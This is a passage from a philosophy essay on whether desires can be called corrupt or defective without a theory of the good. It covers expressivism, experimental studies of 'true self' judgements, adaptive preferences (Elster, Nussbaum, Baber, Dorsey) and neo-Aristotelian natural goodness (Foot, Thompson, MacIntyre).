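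Street makes this easier to accept by asking us to imagine such a person in detail. The historical Caligula presumably had attachments, fears and hopes that conflicted with his cruelty, so his own values may have given him reasons to stop. Someone with none of these would be more like a dangerous alien than a bad man. It is less surprising that such a being lacks our reasons, though we would still have excellent reasons to lock it up.

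The title of Street's article refers to a man, invented by Parfit, who cares about his future pleasures and pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would happily schedule an agonising operation for next Tuesday to avoid a mild pain on Wednesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) criticises Street's treatment of him, but accepts her observation that his earlier and later selves are in conflict if his preferences change at midnight and he regrets the operation once Tuesday comes. A constructivist can then point to a conflict between two of his own points of view, which she can't do with Caligula, but she still has to say which point of view should prevail.

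Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn and Gibbard hold that someone who calls a desire corrupt is expressing an attitude towards it, not describing a property it has. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard argues that to call something rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it. We accept norms against torturing people for pleasure, and these norms apply to Caligula whether or not he accepts them. So expressivists can sincerely say that his desire is corrupt, and even that he has a reason to give it up.

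Blackburn denies that cruelty is bad only because we disapprove of it. He thinks that when we say cruelty would still be bad if we all came to enjoy it, we are expressing another attitude, which is opposition to cruelty in that situation too.

Caligula can call our pity corrupt, and he would be expressing his norms as sincerely as we express ours. Expressivists don't think this creates a tie, because we can only judge the dispute from within our own values, which condemn him.

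Blackburn explains how we ourselves could be wrong by saying, roughly, that our present attitudes might not survive changes that we would recognise as improvements. Andy Egan objected in 2007 that if an attitude of mine would survive every change that I would count as an improvement, then on this account I can't be mistaken in holding it. Yet other people can be mistaken in holding equally stable attitudes, as we think Caligula would be if his cruelty were this stable.

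### Condemning a desire without a theory of the good

Someone who hates cruelty can condemn Caligula's desire without a general account of how people should live. Her verdict relies on a value, so it meets the piecemeal reading of "without a theory of the good" but not the strict one. If expressivists are right about what she is doing, her verdict doesn't need a hidden theory to justify it. She defends it by drawing on other things she cares about.

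Caligula is an unusually easy case, however, because almost everyone shares the critic's attitude and because her complaint is that his desire is immoral. Someone who criticises the grass-counter means that his life is going badly for him. If she says he is wasting his life, she expresses a norm against spending one's life that way, but she still has to explain why the norm doesn't also condemn stamp collecting. A full explanation would probably amount to a theory of the good. Expressivism describes what it is to accept such a theory, but it doesn't show that she can do without one. An Aristotelian could even be an expressivist about flourishing, though most Aristotelians would insist that corruption is a fact about the person.

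Expressivism lets critics identify defective preferences without a theory of the good when they make isolated judgments they feel sure of. When their judgments have to extend to new cases, or to persuade people who don't already agree, it mostly replaces the question of what is good with the question of which norms to accept.

A person's own attitudes are a better basis for persuading him than someone else's norms. A doctor who tells an unwilling addict that he himself wants to stop gives him a reason he can recognise. If she tells a willing addict that her norms condemn his craving, she expresses her own values without giving him such a reason.

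### Whose values decide what counts as someone's own desire?

The example of the unwilling addict convinces many readers that a craving he rejects isn't really part of him. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Knobe (2024) argues that they see the craving as foreign because they think using the drug is bad, and that the addict's rejection of the craving plays no part in their judgment.

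Knobe asks readers to compare three versions of a story about a woman called Sandra. In the first, she craves heroin and wishes she didn't. In the second, heroin disgusts her, but her friends use it and she wishes she could lose the disgust and join them. She rejects a part of herself in both versions, yet people tend to think the disgust belongs to her true self and the craving doesn't. In the third, Sandra is a student who feels drawn to one subject but always concludes, on reflection, that she should study another. Knobe says most people then see her true self in the attraction she rejects. He gives no figures for these stories, but other experiments have tested the same idea.

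Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) reported three studies of how people decide which behaviour reflects a person's true self. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two with 803 Americans. In one of these, participants read about people who had changed for the better, for the worse, or in a morally neutral way, and said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from others, or from neither. On average, they attributed 2.72 of the four good changes and 2.14 of the four bad ones to the true self. When the change concerned alcoholism, 65% attributed a change for the better to the true self, while 35% did so for a change for the worse. The counts for each story show that the pattern wasn't universal, since more participants attributed a boss's change to his true self when he changed for the worse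 than when he changed for the better.

The other study used changes that liberals or conservatives were likely to favour, such as from sexist to egalitarian or from unpatriotic to patriotic. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how far each change revealed a true self that had always been there.

| Participants | Average rating of liberal changes | Average rating of conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
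| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Lee and Feldman found a smaller effect of good and bad changes than the original studies did (0.20 against 0.39, on a scale from 0 for no effect to 1 for the maximum) and a much larger effect of politics (0.35 against 0.04).

Neither study described what the changed person thought of his own desires. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) reports an experiment that included this kind of information. In it, 54 students read stories from earlier work by Knobe and Erica Roedder. In one story, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels drawn to discriminate, and wishes he didn't. In the other, he believes in discrimination but sometimes feels drawn to treat people equally, and wishes he didn't. Jim rejects the urge in both stories, so an endorsement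 theory implies that he doesn't value what either urge draws him to. Students rated whether he actually values it on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement). The average was 4.41 for equality and 6.63 for discrimination, so they agreed more that he values equality. Their ratings of his true self differed in the same direction, while their ratings of his feelings and beliefs hardly differed.

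These results count against endorsement as an account of how people ordinarily decide, but an average of 4.41 is only slightly on the side of agreement. Because Jim rejects his urge in both stories, the experiment can't measure how much difference his rejection makes.

*The Head, Heart, and Soul*, which reports four experiments with 3,399 American adults, comes closer to testing reflection itself. In the first experiment, participants judged whether a person's "gut" or "head" revealed the person's authentic preference when the two favoured different options. When the gut favoured something bad, such as stealing a sandwich, about 51% chose the head and 15% the gut. When the head favoured the bad option, about 46% chose the gut and 15% the head. In neutral cases, 54.5% chose the gut and 42.5% the head, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so this result only weakly supports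 Knobe's claim about the student choosing a subject.

People don't seem to know they judge this way. In two further surveys of about 200 people each, researchers asked directly what reveals a true preference in a moral decision. Most participants chose gut instinct, and no more than about 12% chose whatever is good or right.

Judgments about addiction show a similar pattern. In the first of six studies in *Addiction, Identity, Morality* (Earp, Skorburg and colleagues, 2019), 235 participants rated how much a man had changed as a person, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely). The average was 74 when he became addicted to drugs and 65 when he recovered. The unpleasant physical effects of addiction could explain that difference, but later studies specified a drug's moral effects, and people again saw more change in someone who became morally worse than in someone who became morally better.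 So when families say that an addict is no longer himself, they may partly mean that he has become a worse person.

The experiments weaken one argument for the endorsement standard, since readers might regard the addict's craving as foreign even if he had never rejected it. They don't prove that Frankfurt or Watson chose the wrong standard. People also make systematic mistakes about probability, and mathematicians don't revise the theory to fit them. An Aristotelian might take the results as evidence that we already understand people in terms of what is good for them, while an expressivist would expect people to project their own norms onto others. The results don't show which interpretation is correct, because the experiments measured what participants thought was good, not whether they were right.

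The findings matter to anyone who overrules a person in the name of what she "really" wants. A doctor who believes a patient's refusal of treatment isn't her own may be relying on her attitudes or on his own opinion of the refusal, and he may not be able to tell which. He can ask her whether she wishes she felt differently. He can also ask himself whether he would have dismissed her decision as readily if she had accepted the treatment but wished she wanted to refuse it.

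## Preferences adapted to deprivation

If hardship has shaped both a patient's feelings and her wishes about them, a doctor learns little by asking whether she wishes she felt differently. The contented woman among the six cases, for instance, may not wish that she wanted more than the little she has. Many philosophers would call her preferences adaptive, meaning that a lack of better options formed or reshaped them.

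### The fox and the grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preferences". His *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster uses the fable against utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that measure, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he expected not to get them, so his opinion is a poor reason to keep them from him.

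The fox in the fable wrongly believes the grapes are sour, so Hume could criticise his preference. A fox who has no opinion about the taste and has just stopped wanting grapes is harder to criticise, because he has no false belief and no unsatisfied desire. Elster's complaint applies to him as well, because a process he is unaware of has fitted his desires to what he can get.

Elster contrasts this with "character planning", in which someone deliberately changes her own desires. A Buddhist who trains himself to want less knows what he is doing and why. Resignation is also different, because a resigned fox still thinks the grapes would be delicious but no longer dwells on them. Someone may also make a reasonable choice among bad options. A woman who stays with a violent husband because she would otherwise be homeless prefers a violent home to the street, but she prefers a safe home to both.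 She and the resigned fox both still prefer the better thing, although an observer who sees only their behavior could easily think otherwise.

### Contentment as a measure of welfare

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum made adaptation a central argument against measuring welfare by how satisfied people are. They propose looking instead at capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be.

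Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, quotes one of Nussbaum's main cases. In Andhra Pradesh, India, Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government "consciousness-raising" programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about their physical situation. Afterwards they were far more discontented, and they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. A satisfaction survey would probably have shown that the programme had made them worse off. Nussbaum concludes that the programme relied on an idea of good human functioning to challenge entrenched preferences.

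Nussbaum doesn't object to all adaptation. A child who gives up his hope of flying like a bird, for example, saves himself a lifetime of frustration. *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo, 2014) discusses a passage in which she says that distinguishing this child from the women requires a substantive theory of justice and of central goods. If she is right, people can recognise adaptation without a theory of the good, but they need one to tell which adaptations to worry about.

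### How the preference arose

Two invented cases test this claim. Asha works as hard as her husband but eats after him and gets less food. She is often weak, but she is content and prefers this arrangement to equal shares. Ruth lost the use of her legs in an accident in her teens. She was miserable for a year or two, but now likes her life and says she wouldn't accept a cure. Most people suspect something is wrong with Asha's preference, but many are much less sure about Ruth's.

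Elster's standard doesn't explain the difference. If Asha stopped wanting more food because there was none, and didn't notice this happening, her preference is adaptive. Ruth never decided to become content either, so her preference may be adaptive for the same reason, and so may the child's acceptance that he will never fly. The standard may not even apply to Asha. Perhaps her mother taught her from infancy that wives should eat less, and she would leave the larger share for her husband even if the house were full of food. In that case, she may never have adjusted her wants to a shortage.

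Applying Elster's standard requires psychology but no view about what is good for Asha. However, the standard provides no reason to think that a preference with this kind of history is suspect. The philosopher Ben Colburn offers one based on autonomy, by which he means that people decide for themselves what to want. He argues that adaptation depends on covert influence, which works only if it stays hidden from the person. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes sour if he realised he thought so only because they were out of reach. The Buddhist, by contrast, can know exactly why he wants less and still want less.

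This suggests telling people how they came to have a preference and seeing whether they can accept the explanation and still keep the preference. Asha might reply that there isn't enough for everyone and that she would rather be the one who has less. Ruth might say that of course she got used to her body, and that she discovered things in her life that she wouldn't give up. If these replies are sincere, no hidden influence sustains either preference. If Asha can't bear to hear the explanation, or loses her contentment once she accepts it, Colburn's account gives us a reason to discount her preference.

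This test requires no theory of the good, but it shows only how the preference came about. Asha may pass it and still be going hungry. The child's adaptation fails the test if he could never have given up his hope of flying while understanding why he was losing it, yet the adaptation does him no harm.

### What the preference is for

Nussbaum's standard concerns what people prefer. She never defined adaptive preferences, but Terlazzo reconstructs two definitions from her writings. In her work of the early 1990s, a person seems to have an adaptive preference if she fails to recognise the value of something on Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, which includes bodily health, practical reason and play. Nussbaum's later work suggests a narrower definition, by which a person has an adaptive preference if she lacks a desire for something on the list and this lack formed while she lacked the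 capability for it. A woman who can eat well but places no value on health would have an adaptive preference only by the early definition. Someone who fasts for religious reasons need not have one by either definition, since she can value food and still value her religion more.

The philosopher Serene Khader stated a more explicit standard in 2012, under which a preference is adaptive if it is incompatible with the person's basic welfare and causally related to the oppressive conditions in which she formed it. One sign of the causal relation is that the preference would disappear if she had better conditions or knew more facts. The standard excludes the child who wanted to fly, because his basic welfare never depended on flying. It also excludes a woman who would go on eating less in a prosperous household where she could have whatever she liked.

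Both philosophers give the verdict most people expect about Asha. Too little food damages her health, and she would probably eat more if her family had plenty and nobody disapproved. Ruth's case depends on what we count as better conditions. With ramps, a good wheelchair and neighbours who don't pity her, she would probably be more attached to her life than she is now, so her preference doesn't look adaptive. But if "better conditions" means having legs that work, we have already assumed that her disability is bad for her. The same question arises about Nussbaum's list. Ruth lacks a capability on the list if it includes walking, but if it includes getting from place to place instead, she has that capability whenever the streets and buildings suit her wheelchair.

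This standard relies most on a theory of the good. Nussbaum first derived her list from an account of what makes a life human. By the late 1990s she presented it as a political list, which people with different religions and philosophies could all accept as a basis for constitutional guarantees. Terlazzo thinks the change is incomplete, because Nussbaum continued to say that the capabilities make a life "fully human". Khader's appeal to basic welfare assumes less, but it too requires a standard of welfare that doesn't depend on what the person wants. Asha's case can be settled with the single judgement that chronic hunger is bad for people, but no equally uncontroversial premise would settle Ruth's.

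Terlazzo objects that a state which adopts a standard of this kind fails to respect some of its citizens. She thinks a state should let people live by their own convictions and also treat them as authorities on their own good. Nussbaum's state does the first, since it offers people capabilities and leaves them free not to use them. To explain how it fails to do the second, Terlazzo compares the rule in the United States Constitution that gives each state two senators with the Declaration of Independence's claim that all men are created equal. A citizen who dislikes the rule about senators has merely lost a political argument, whereas the Declaration implies that someone who rejects equality is wrong about a moral truth. A state that officially lists what makes a life human implies the same about anyone who sees no value in an item on the list.

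Nussbaum could answer that a state has to decide what to provide, and that it can offer Asha food without publicly judging her values. This is a good reply about food, but it works less well for a programme meant to change what Asha wants, because its organisers have to believe she is mistaken.

### What else was on offer

Terlazzo's 2016 alternative requires that a person had good options and reflected on them, but doesn't restrict what she then prefers. If Asha could have had an equal share, considered it seriously and still chose less, her preference is autonomous. If she never had that option, we can say that her circumstances left her with too little autonomy, and we don't have to say that a woman who puts her husband first is wrong about how to live.

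The standard still uses a theory of the good, or part of one, because Terlazzo requires the alternatives to be genuinely valuable. Suppose we required only that Asha regard them as worth considering. She might then weigh with great care whether to eat after her husband or after her mother-in-law, and we would have to count her choice as fully her own. To explain why these two options aren't enough, we have to say something about which options are worth having. But we need fewer such judgements than Nussbaum does. We have to agree that equal shares would be a good option for Asha, but not that they would be the best one.

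Ruth's case is a bigger problem for the standard. No cure exists, so she has never been able to choose between walking and not walking. If that makes her preference adaptive, then so is nearly everyone's preference for the body they were born with. Most people who can walk have never had a real chance to live as Ruth does, and few have thought about it. A defender of the standard could say that a person needs to have had alternatives only where society could have provided them. Ruth's preference would then meet the standard if she had good choices of work, friends and places to live. But the standard would then depend on what society ought to have offered her, which makes it a standard of justice as much as of autonomy.

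Someone could also combine the standards and discount a preference only if the person had no real alternatives and the preference conflicts with her basic welfare. This standard wouldn't discount the preference of the child who wanted to fly, because he has lost nothing he needed. It also wouldn't discount the preference of a woman who starves herself after real reflection on good alternatives. That respects her judgement, but many people will think it is the wrong result.

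### In defence of adapted preferences

Donald Bruckner argues that philosophers have dismissed many adaptive preferences that are rational. People choose careers, hobbies and spouses partly because they are available, and are often right to care about them. Bruckner separates the rational preferences from the rest by the person's own appraisal of them. Ruth approves of hers, while the fox might not approve of his if he understood it. This test uses no theory of the good, but it has the same weakness as Frankfurt's appeal to higher-order desires, because if deprivation shaped what Asha wants, it may also have shaped what she approves of.

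Baber goes further and doubts that most of the women in these discussions have adaptive preferences. Since a preference is a ranking, a person can have one without craving what she ranks higher. For Baber, someone prefers clean water to dirty water if she would choose the clean water after deliberating properly with all the relevant information, even if she never longs for it.

One of the women Nussbaum wrote about, Jayamma, hauled bricks at a kiln where women earned less than men for heavier work. She didn't protest or get upset. Nussbaum thought she lacked a sense of herself as someone with rights. Baber thinks that Jayamma, like anyone else, would have preferred a better job, but since she couldn't get one, she sensibly avoided being frustrated with the job she had. Vasanti, whom Nussbaum also wrote about, stayed for years with a husband who beat her because she believed that the alternative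 was begging in the street. When she learned that her own family would take her back, contrary to custom, she left him and returned to them.

If this is right, a utilitarian who counts preferences rather than felt desires can answer Sen and Nussbaum. Jayamma would be better off with a better job because she ranks it above the one she has, however calm she feels about her current job. The same reasoning explains why it is usually better to improve people's lives than to help them adjust, since adjustment only spares Jayamma the frustration, while a better job would also get her out of the kiln.

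Baber contrasts these women with the employees held hostage in a Stockholm bank in 1973, who grew attached to their captors, rejected the government's help, and defended the robbers after being freed. One hostage telephoned the prime minister and begged him to let her leave with the robbers. The hostages' preferences really had changed, so they didn't take the chance to escape. This suggests that preferences can be tested without a theory of the good, by making the better option available, convincing people that it is, and seeing whether they take it.

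The test is useful, but Baber's definition may make adaptation seem rarer than it is, because anyone who takes the better option counts as having preferred it all along. Elster would say the fox who jumps for the grapes once he can reach them lost his desire for them and then recovered it, and the jump is consistent with both accounts. Baber also fairly criticizes Nussbaum for guessing at what Jayamma thought about her rights, but Baber's account of Jayamma's ranking is also a guess, though a charitable one.

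World Bank survey figures that Baber cites also leave it unclear whether women's preferences changed or only what they reported. In Nigeria, the share of women who said that a husband may beat his wife fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. In Benin, it fell from 39% to 10% over a similar period. Education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting the practice. Baber suggests that many women had been reporting the local rules rather than their own preferences, and that education taught them that other people live by different rules. But schooling may also have changed what some of them wanted.

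### Taking disabled people's word for it

Unlike Jayamma, Ruth says she wouldn't take the alternative. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends a "mere-difference" view of disability, on which being disabled makes a person different but doesn't by itself make her worse off. Much of what is hard about Ruth's life may come from stairs and other people's attitudes. Barnes has argued that the capability approach would lead us to dismiss the preferences of many physically disabled people as adaptive.

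Ruth's report that her life is good is some evidence that disability needn't make people worse off. A critic who dismisses the report as adaptive because disability is obviously bad for her argues in a circle, by assuming what her report was evidence against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* rejects definitions of disability that include harm for a similar reason, since they settle how disability affects well-being before anyone has investigated it. Its example is Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu's "welfarist" definition. Kahane and Savulescu also dispute Barnes's view, saying that she fails to explain their conviction that it is wrong to cause disability. Barnes answers in *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu* that they misdescribe her position and overlook how hard it is to know about disability from outside.

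None of this shows that Ruth is right about her life. People can be wrong about how well off they are, and some disabilities involve constant pain, and nobody needs a theory of the good to count that as bad. But a critic needs a reason to doubt Ruth other than that she is disabled and content.

For some purposes we don't have to decide whether she is right. *Disability, rationality, and justice: disambiguating adaptive preferences* distinguishes preferences that are unreliable guides to a person's well-being from those that are unreliable guides to what she is entitled to. It classes both kinds as non-autonomous, but only the first as irrational. If Ruth says she doesn't mind being unable to enter the town hall, the council can still build a ramp because citizens are entitled to enter, without implying that she reasons badly or has a bad life. Likewise, Asha's contentment doesn't entitle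 her husband to the larger share. This answers Elster's original worry about letting adapted wants determine who gets what, but it relies on a theory of justice and leaves open whether the preferences are bad guides to Asha's and Ruth's own good.

### Is adaptation a red herring?

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if such preferences are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether the usual examples are problematic. Applied to the standards above, his challenge runs roughly as follows:

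1. Some adaptive preferences are harmless, such as the child's acceptance that he can't fly. So adaptation alone is not a defect.
2. Something else must therefore distinguish the troubling ones, such as their content, a lack of autonomy, or bad conditions.
3. If the proposed feature doesn't pick out the troubling cases, the explanation fails.
4. If it does pick them out, it would be just as troubling in a preference that has nothing to do with adaptation.
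5. So either the explanation fails or adaptation plays no part in it.

If Asha's preference is defective because hunger is bad for her, then a rich woman's preference to go hungry is defective too, however many alternatives she had. If it is defective because a hidden influence produced it, then so is a preference that a hypnotist implanted in someone with every advantage. We could say that a preference is defective only if it has a combination of features, including adaptation. But then we have to explain what adaptation adds, since hunger and hidden influence are already bad without it.

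*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) replies that some adaptive preferences contain a mistake in reasoning that comes from adaptation itself. Suppose a woman with a long commute is choosing a car and ranks fuel efficiency above a handsome interior. She then learns that the efficient car isn't for sale, and decides that interiors matter more. But her commute hasn't changed, and being unable to buy the efficient car gives her no reason to care less about fuel. She could reasonably buy the handsome car as the best one left, as long as she didn't change her opinion of what makes a car good. The fox makes a similar mistake when he changes his opinion of what the grapes are like.

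This standard needs only the ordinary norm that reasons should bear on what they are reasons for, so it is good-free even on the strict reading. Its results are also sensible in some versions of our two cases. Asha reasons badly if she used to care about her strength and her only reason for deciding it was unimportant was that she couldn't get enough food. Ruth doesn't reason badly if she changed her mind after finding out what life in a wheelchair was like. But if Asha never valued her strength, she hasn't changed her mind about it and so doesn't make this mistake. The standard also doesn't fully answer Dorsey. The driver would reason just as badly if she changed her ranking because a salesman had flattered her, so the fault seems to be relying on an irrelevant reason, and unavailability is one example of such a reason.

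A better reply is to agree with Dorsey that adaptation isn't the defect, and to treat it as evidence about how far to rely on a preference. Suppose half the women in a village get enough to eat, and 90% of the well-fed women say they are content with their food, compared with 30% of the underfed. A woman who says she is content then has a 75% chance of being well fed, so her answer is some evidence that she is. Now suppose the underfed women adapt until 90% of them are content too. The chance falls to 50%, the same as before anyone asked her. Her contentment is no longer evidence of whether she is well fed, although the contentment itself may not be defective.

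Disregarding Asha's contentment on this ground requires no theory of the good, but it doesn't show that she is badly off. To show that, we need other evidence, such as her weight and tiredness, and the judgement that these are bad for her. Ruth's case then looks different. If we set aside her contentment because she would have adapted to almost anything, we are left with no verdict on whether her disability harms her. We should be equally wary when people who can walk say that they would hate to live as she does, since they have adapted to their own bodies.

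A desire-satisfaction theorist has to modify this reply, because on that theory Asha's basic desires determine what is good for her and are not just evidence of it. The theorist can say instead that Asha's contentment is poor evidence of how she ranks the alternatives, and can use Baber's test to find out. If Asha takes an equal share once there is plenty of food and nobody will resent it, she already ranked it higher by Baber's definition, or has come to do so by Elster's. If she understands what hunger is doing to her body and still takes less, her adaptation is no longer a reason to doubt what she prefers. Anyone who still thinks her preference is defective has to say that hunger is bad for her whatever she wants.

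## Corrupted desire in Aristotelian ethics

Aristotelians would say that hunger is bad for Asha whatever she wants. They base this on an account of how human beings live well, and the same account lets them call some desires corrupt.

### The apparent good

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle raises a puzzle about what people wish for. If they wish only for what is good, a man who chooses badly did not wish for the thing he chose. If they wish for whatever seems good to them, nothing is by nature worth wishing for, since opposite things seem good to different people. Aristotle answers that everyone wishes for what seems good to him, and that what seems good to a good person really is good. He compares this with taste. Sweet things don't taste sweet to a man with a fever, but we trust the healthy man's sense of taste rather than conclude that sweetness is a matter of opinion.

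Aristotle calls the good person the measure of what is good. He thinks she sees what is good accurately, as a good thermometer measures temperature, and that her approval doesn't make things good. Hume also treats qualified judges as a standard, but for him their agreement is all there is to being right.

People come to see the good wrongly mainly through bad habits. Aristotle thinks that we acquire a character much as we acquire a skill. People who build well become good builders, and people who build badly become bad ones. Suppose a boy discovers that he can get his way by humiliating other children, and enjoys it. The more he does it, the more he enjoys it, and by the time he is thirty it seems to him the obvious way to treat people. He hasn't forgotten any facts or made a mistake in logic. Aristotle observes that pleasure distorts beliefs about how to act, though not beliefs about the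 angles of a triangle, and that it eventually leaves a person unable to see what he should be aiming at.

### Weakness of will and vice

A weak-willed person, whom older translations call "incontinent", pursues pleasures he thinks he should avoid. A weak-willed glutton takes a third helping against his better judgement and regrets it, while a vicious glutton takes it because he thinks one should always enjoy whatever is at hand, and he regrets nothing. In the chapter that one translation heads *Incontinence compared with vice and virtue*, Aristotle likens vice to a chronic disease such as consumption, and weakness of will to epilepsy, which comes and goes. He thinks the weak-willed person can recover because he knows what he is doing, while the vicious person doesn't know and is incurable. Elsewhere he compares the weak-willed person to a city that ignores its good laws, and the vicious person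 to a city that obeys bad ones.

Parfit's addict resembles the weak-willed glutton, since he would rather not have his craving. Aristotle might have put such a strong craving in a separate class, because he doesn't treat cravings that come from disease or long habit, such as an urge to eat earth, as vices. Either way, Aristotle and Frankfurt can both criticise this addict's craving. They disagree about the willing addict, who is glad to have his. That craving passes Frankfurt's test, but for Aristotle the addict's gladness means that his judgement has gone wrong as well as his appetite.

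Tests of information and consistency can't capture this defect in the man who grew up humiliating people. Like Gibbard's Caligula, he may be well informed, consistent and content with what he wants. If he still feels an occasional twinge of pity, losing it would make him more consistent and, for Aristotle, more corrupt. A test could count him as uninformed because he doesn't know that humiliating people is bad, but it would then rely on the value judgement that the informed desire theory was meant to avoid.

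Vicious people who regret nothing may be rare. In book 9 of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle describes bad people as full of regret and in conflict with themselves, which is hard to reconcile with his claim in book 7 that the vicious have no regrets. If book 9 is right, most people with corrupt desires would disown some of them on reflection. Aristotelians and followers of Hume would then often criticise the same desires, though for different reasons.

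### What a living thing needs

Aristotle's account depends on there being some truth for the good person to see. Modern Aristotelians, above all Michael Thompson and Philippa Foot, look for that truth in how we describe living things.

Thompson starts with sentences such as "the wolf hunts in packs", which he calls natural-historical judgements. Their general form is "the S does F", where S is a kind of living thing. Such a judgement can be true even if most members of the kind don't do F. Thompson's example is the mayfly, which breeds shortly before it dies, although most mayflies die too young to breed. Corti explains in *The logical form of a living organism* that, on Thompson's view, these judgements have their own logical form, which we don't derive from experience.

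We rely on descriptions of how a species lives even when we look at a single animal. The forum thread *Furthering Philippa Foot* quotes a passage in which Thompson imagines someone who, while dissecting a living frog, sees something contracting and asks what it is for. The answer is that it is the heart, which circulates the blood. This answer explains what is happening in one frog by describing how frogs in general live.

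A judgement about the kind then supports a criticism of the individual:

1. The S does F.
2. This individual is an S.
3. This individual doesn't do F.
4. So this individual is defective in that respect.

Foot adds in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that F has to matter to how the S lives, for instance by helping it to feed, defend itself or reproduce. If the blue patch on a blue tit's head does nothing for the bird, a blue tit without one isn't defective. She argues that the same pattern applies to the human will. The table shows this pattern in an oak, a wolf and a writer who wants her AI assistant to praise everything she shows it.

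| | Oak | Wolf | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the kind lives | Oaks have deep roots | Wolves hunt together | Human beings learn to judge their own work partly through other people's criticism |
| Why that matters | The roots hold the tree up and draw water | A pack can kill prey that one wolf can't | Critics notice mistakes that people miss in their own work |
| The individual | This oak's roots are shallow | This wolf eats with the pack but won't hunt | This writer wants only praise |
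| What is defective | Its roots | Its behaviour | What she wants |

An oak with shallow roots will probably fall, but a wolf that eats without hunting may do very well, since it gets the meat without risking a kick from the prey. It is still defective as a wolf. If the writer's books sell and she never misses the criticism, someone could say that she is like this wolf. Foot's method would then show that her desire is defective without showing that it is bad for her. Critics have long made the same complaint about Aristotle's function argument.

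Foot replies that a human being's good is not just comfort. She discusses people who died because they refused to collaborate with the Nazis, and holds that in one sense they gave up their happiness, while in another they could not have found happiness by collaborating. Her reply persuades people who already think happiness depends partly on how one lives. Heathwood would say that she is describing virtue or achievement and calling it welfare.

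### Learning that one's desires are disordered

A critic who calls someone's desire defective has to convince that person, and also has to answer expressivists, who think the critic is only expressing an attitude. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre takes up both tasks in *Ethics in the Conflicts of Modernity*, where he argues against expressivism and against the idea that a rational person simply maximises the satisfaction of her preferences.

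In the chapter "Morality and modernity" of *Ethics in the Conflicts of Modernity* (2016), MacIntyre argues that expressivists wrongly assume from the start that no judgement can be both factual and evaluative. A vet who observes that a wolf cub isn't thriving reports something that others can check and also evaluates the cub. MacIntyre thinks we make the same kind of judgement about people. Richard Kraut's review of the book quotes the reply that MacIntyre expects from an expressivist, which is that there are many rival pictures of human flourishing, and whoever acts on one of them is expressing an endorsement that came before any reasoning. MacIntyre concedes that this is an impasse, because the two sides share no standard that could settle it.

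He therefore turns to how people learn to use the word "good". His essay *On Having Survived the Academic Moral Philosophy of the 20th Century* argues that we learn it in practices such as farming, geometry, football and playing in string quartets. There we learn to distinguish what is worth choosing from what we want and from what would please the people we want to please. Suppose a violinist joins a quartet because she wants people to notice her playing. The others tell her she is drowning out the viola. At first she plays more softly to keep her place. After a year she hears what they meant, and wants the quartet to sound right even when nobody notices her. She can now say that her earlier desire was disordered, and explain why.

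A preference maximiser would instead have asked her how much she wanted attention and how much she wanted to stay in the quartet, and told her how to get the best combination of the two. He couldn't have told her to want something else, because the desire that came to matter most to her wasn't yet among her preferences. For this reason, as Kraut reports, MacIntyre doesn't want schools to turn out "autonomous preference maximizers". In *NeoAristotelianism developed in contemporary Thomistic terms*, another chapter of the book, MacIntyre adds that most people take their wants for granted, though powerful institutions such as the state and the market have influenced them. Someone who maximises the satisfaction of those wants serves the institutions without noticing.

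Practices alone can't show which desires are corrupt, since burglars have standards of excellence too. A burglar can learn patience and teamwork from his colleagues and still be wasting his talents. MacIntyre says we then have to ask whether a good burglar is a good human being, which means deciding what place each activity should have in a life. He thinks people can answer this well only with others whom they trust and who are willing to criticise them. Unless they can rely on one another to tell the truth, keep promises and not harm the innocent, fear and deception will distort the discussion. Matthew Sinnicks, reviewing the same book, reports that people also need humility, some detachment from their social roles, and friends who are "ruthlessly critical". According to Sinnicks, MacIntyre thinks the resulting self-knowledge lets people see what is wrong with preference-based accounts of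 well-being.

The argument describes a real kind of change, but expressivists can describe it too. *Are NeoAristotelianism and Expressivism Incompatible?* develops a Frankfurt-inspired expressivist reading of Aristotelian ethics and argues that it makes sense of such changes. On such a reading, the violinist has come to care about something new and to identify with that concern. Her belief that she has improved would express her new attitude, much as a convert's belief that he has seen the light expresses his.

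MacIntyre answers that the two theories fit different people. He thinks expressivists correctly describe how people use "good" when no practice has educated their desires, but mistake this for the only way to use the word. That explains why expressivism might look true in a society like ours, though it won't persuade anyone who doubts that the violinist's desires are better educated rather than just different.

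One part of his account doesn't depend on his being right in this dispute. We could call a preference suspect if the person would drop it after honest criticism from people who neither threaten nor deceive her. This test requires no theory of the good, and it catches defective preferences that the full-information test may miss, because friends notice evasions that more facts wouldn't correct. But it won't detect a defective desire that all her friends share.

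### Doubts about human nature as a standard

Natural selection favours whatever spreads an organism's genes, whether or not it makes the organism's life go well. A man who fathers forty children and abandons them all may be a great evolutionary success. So a standard based on nature seems to favour the wrong things.

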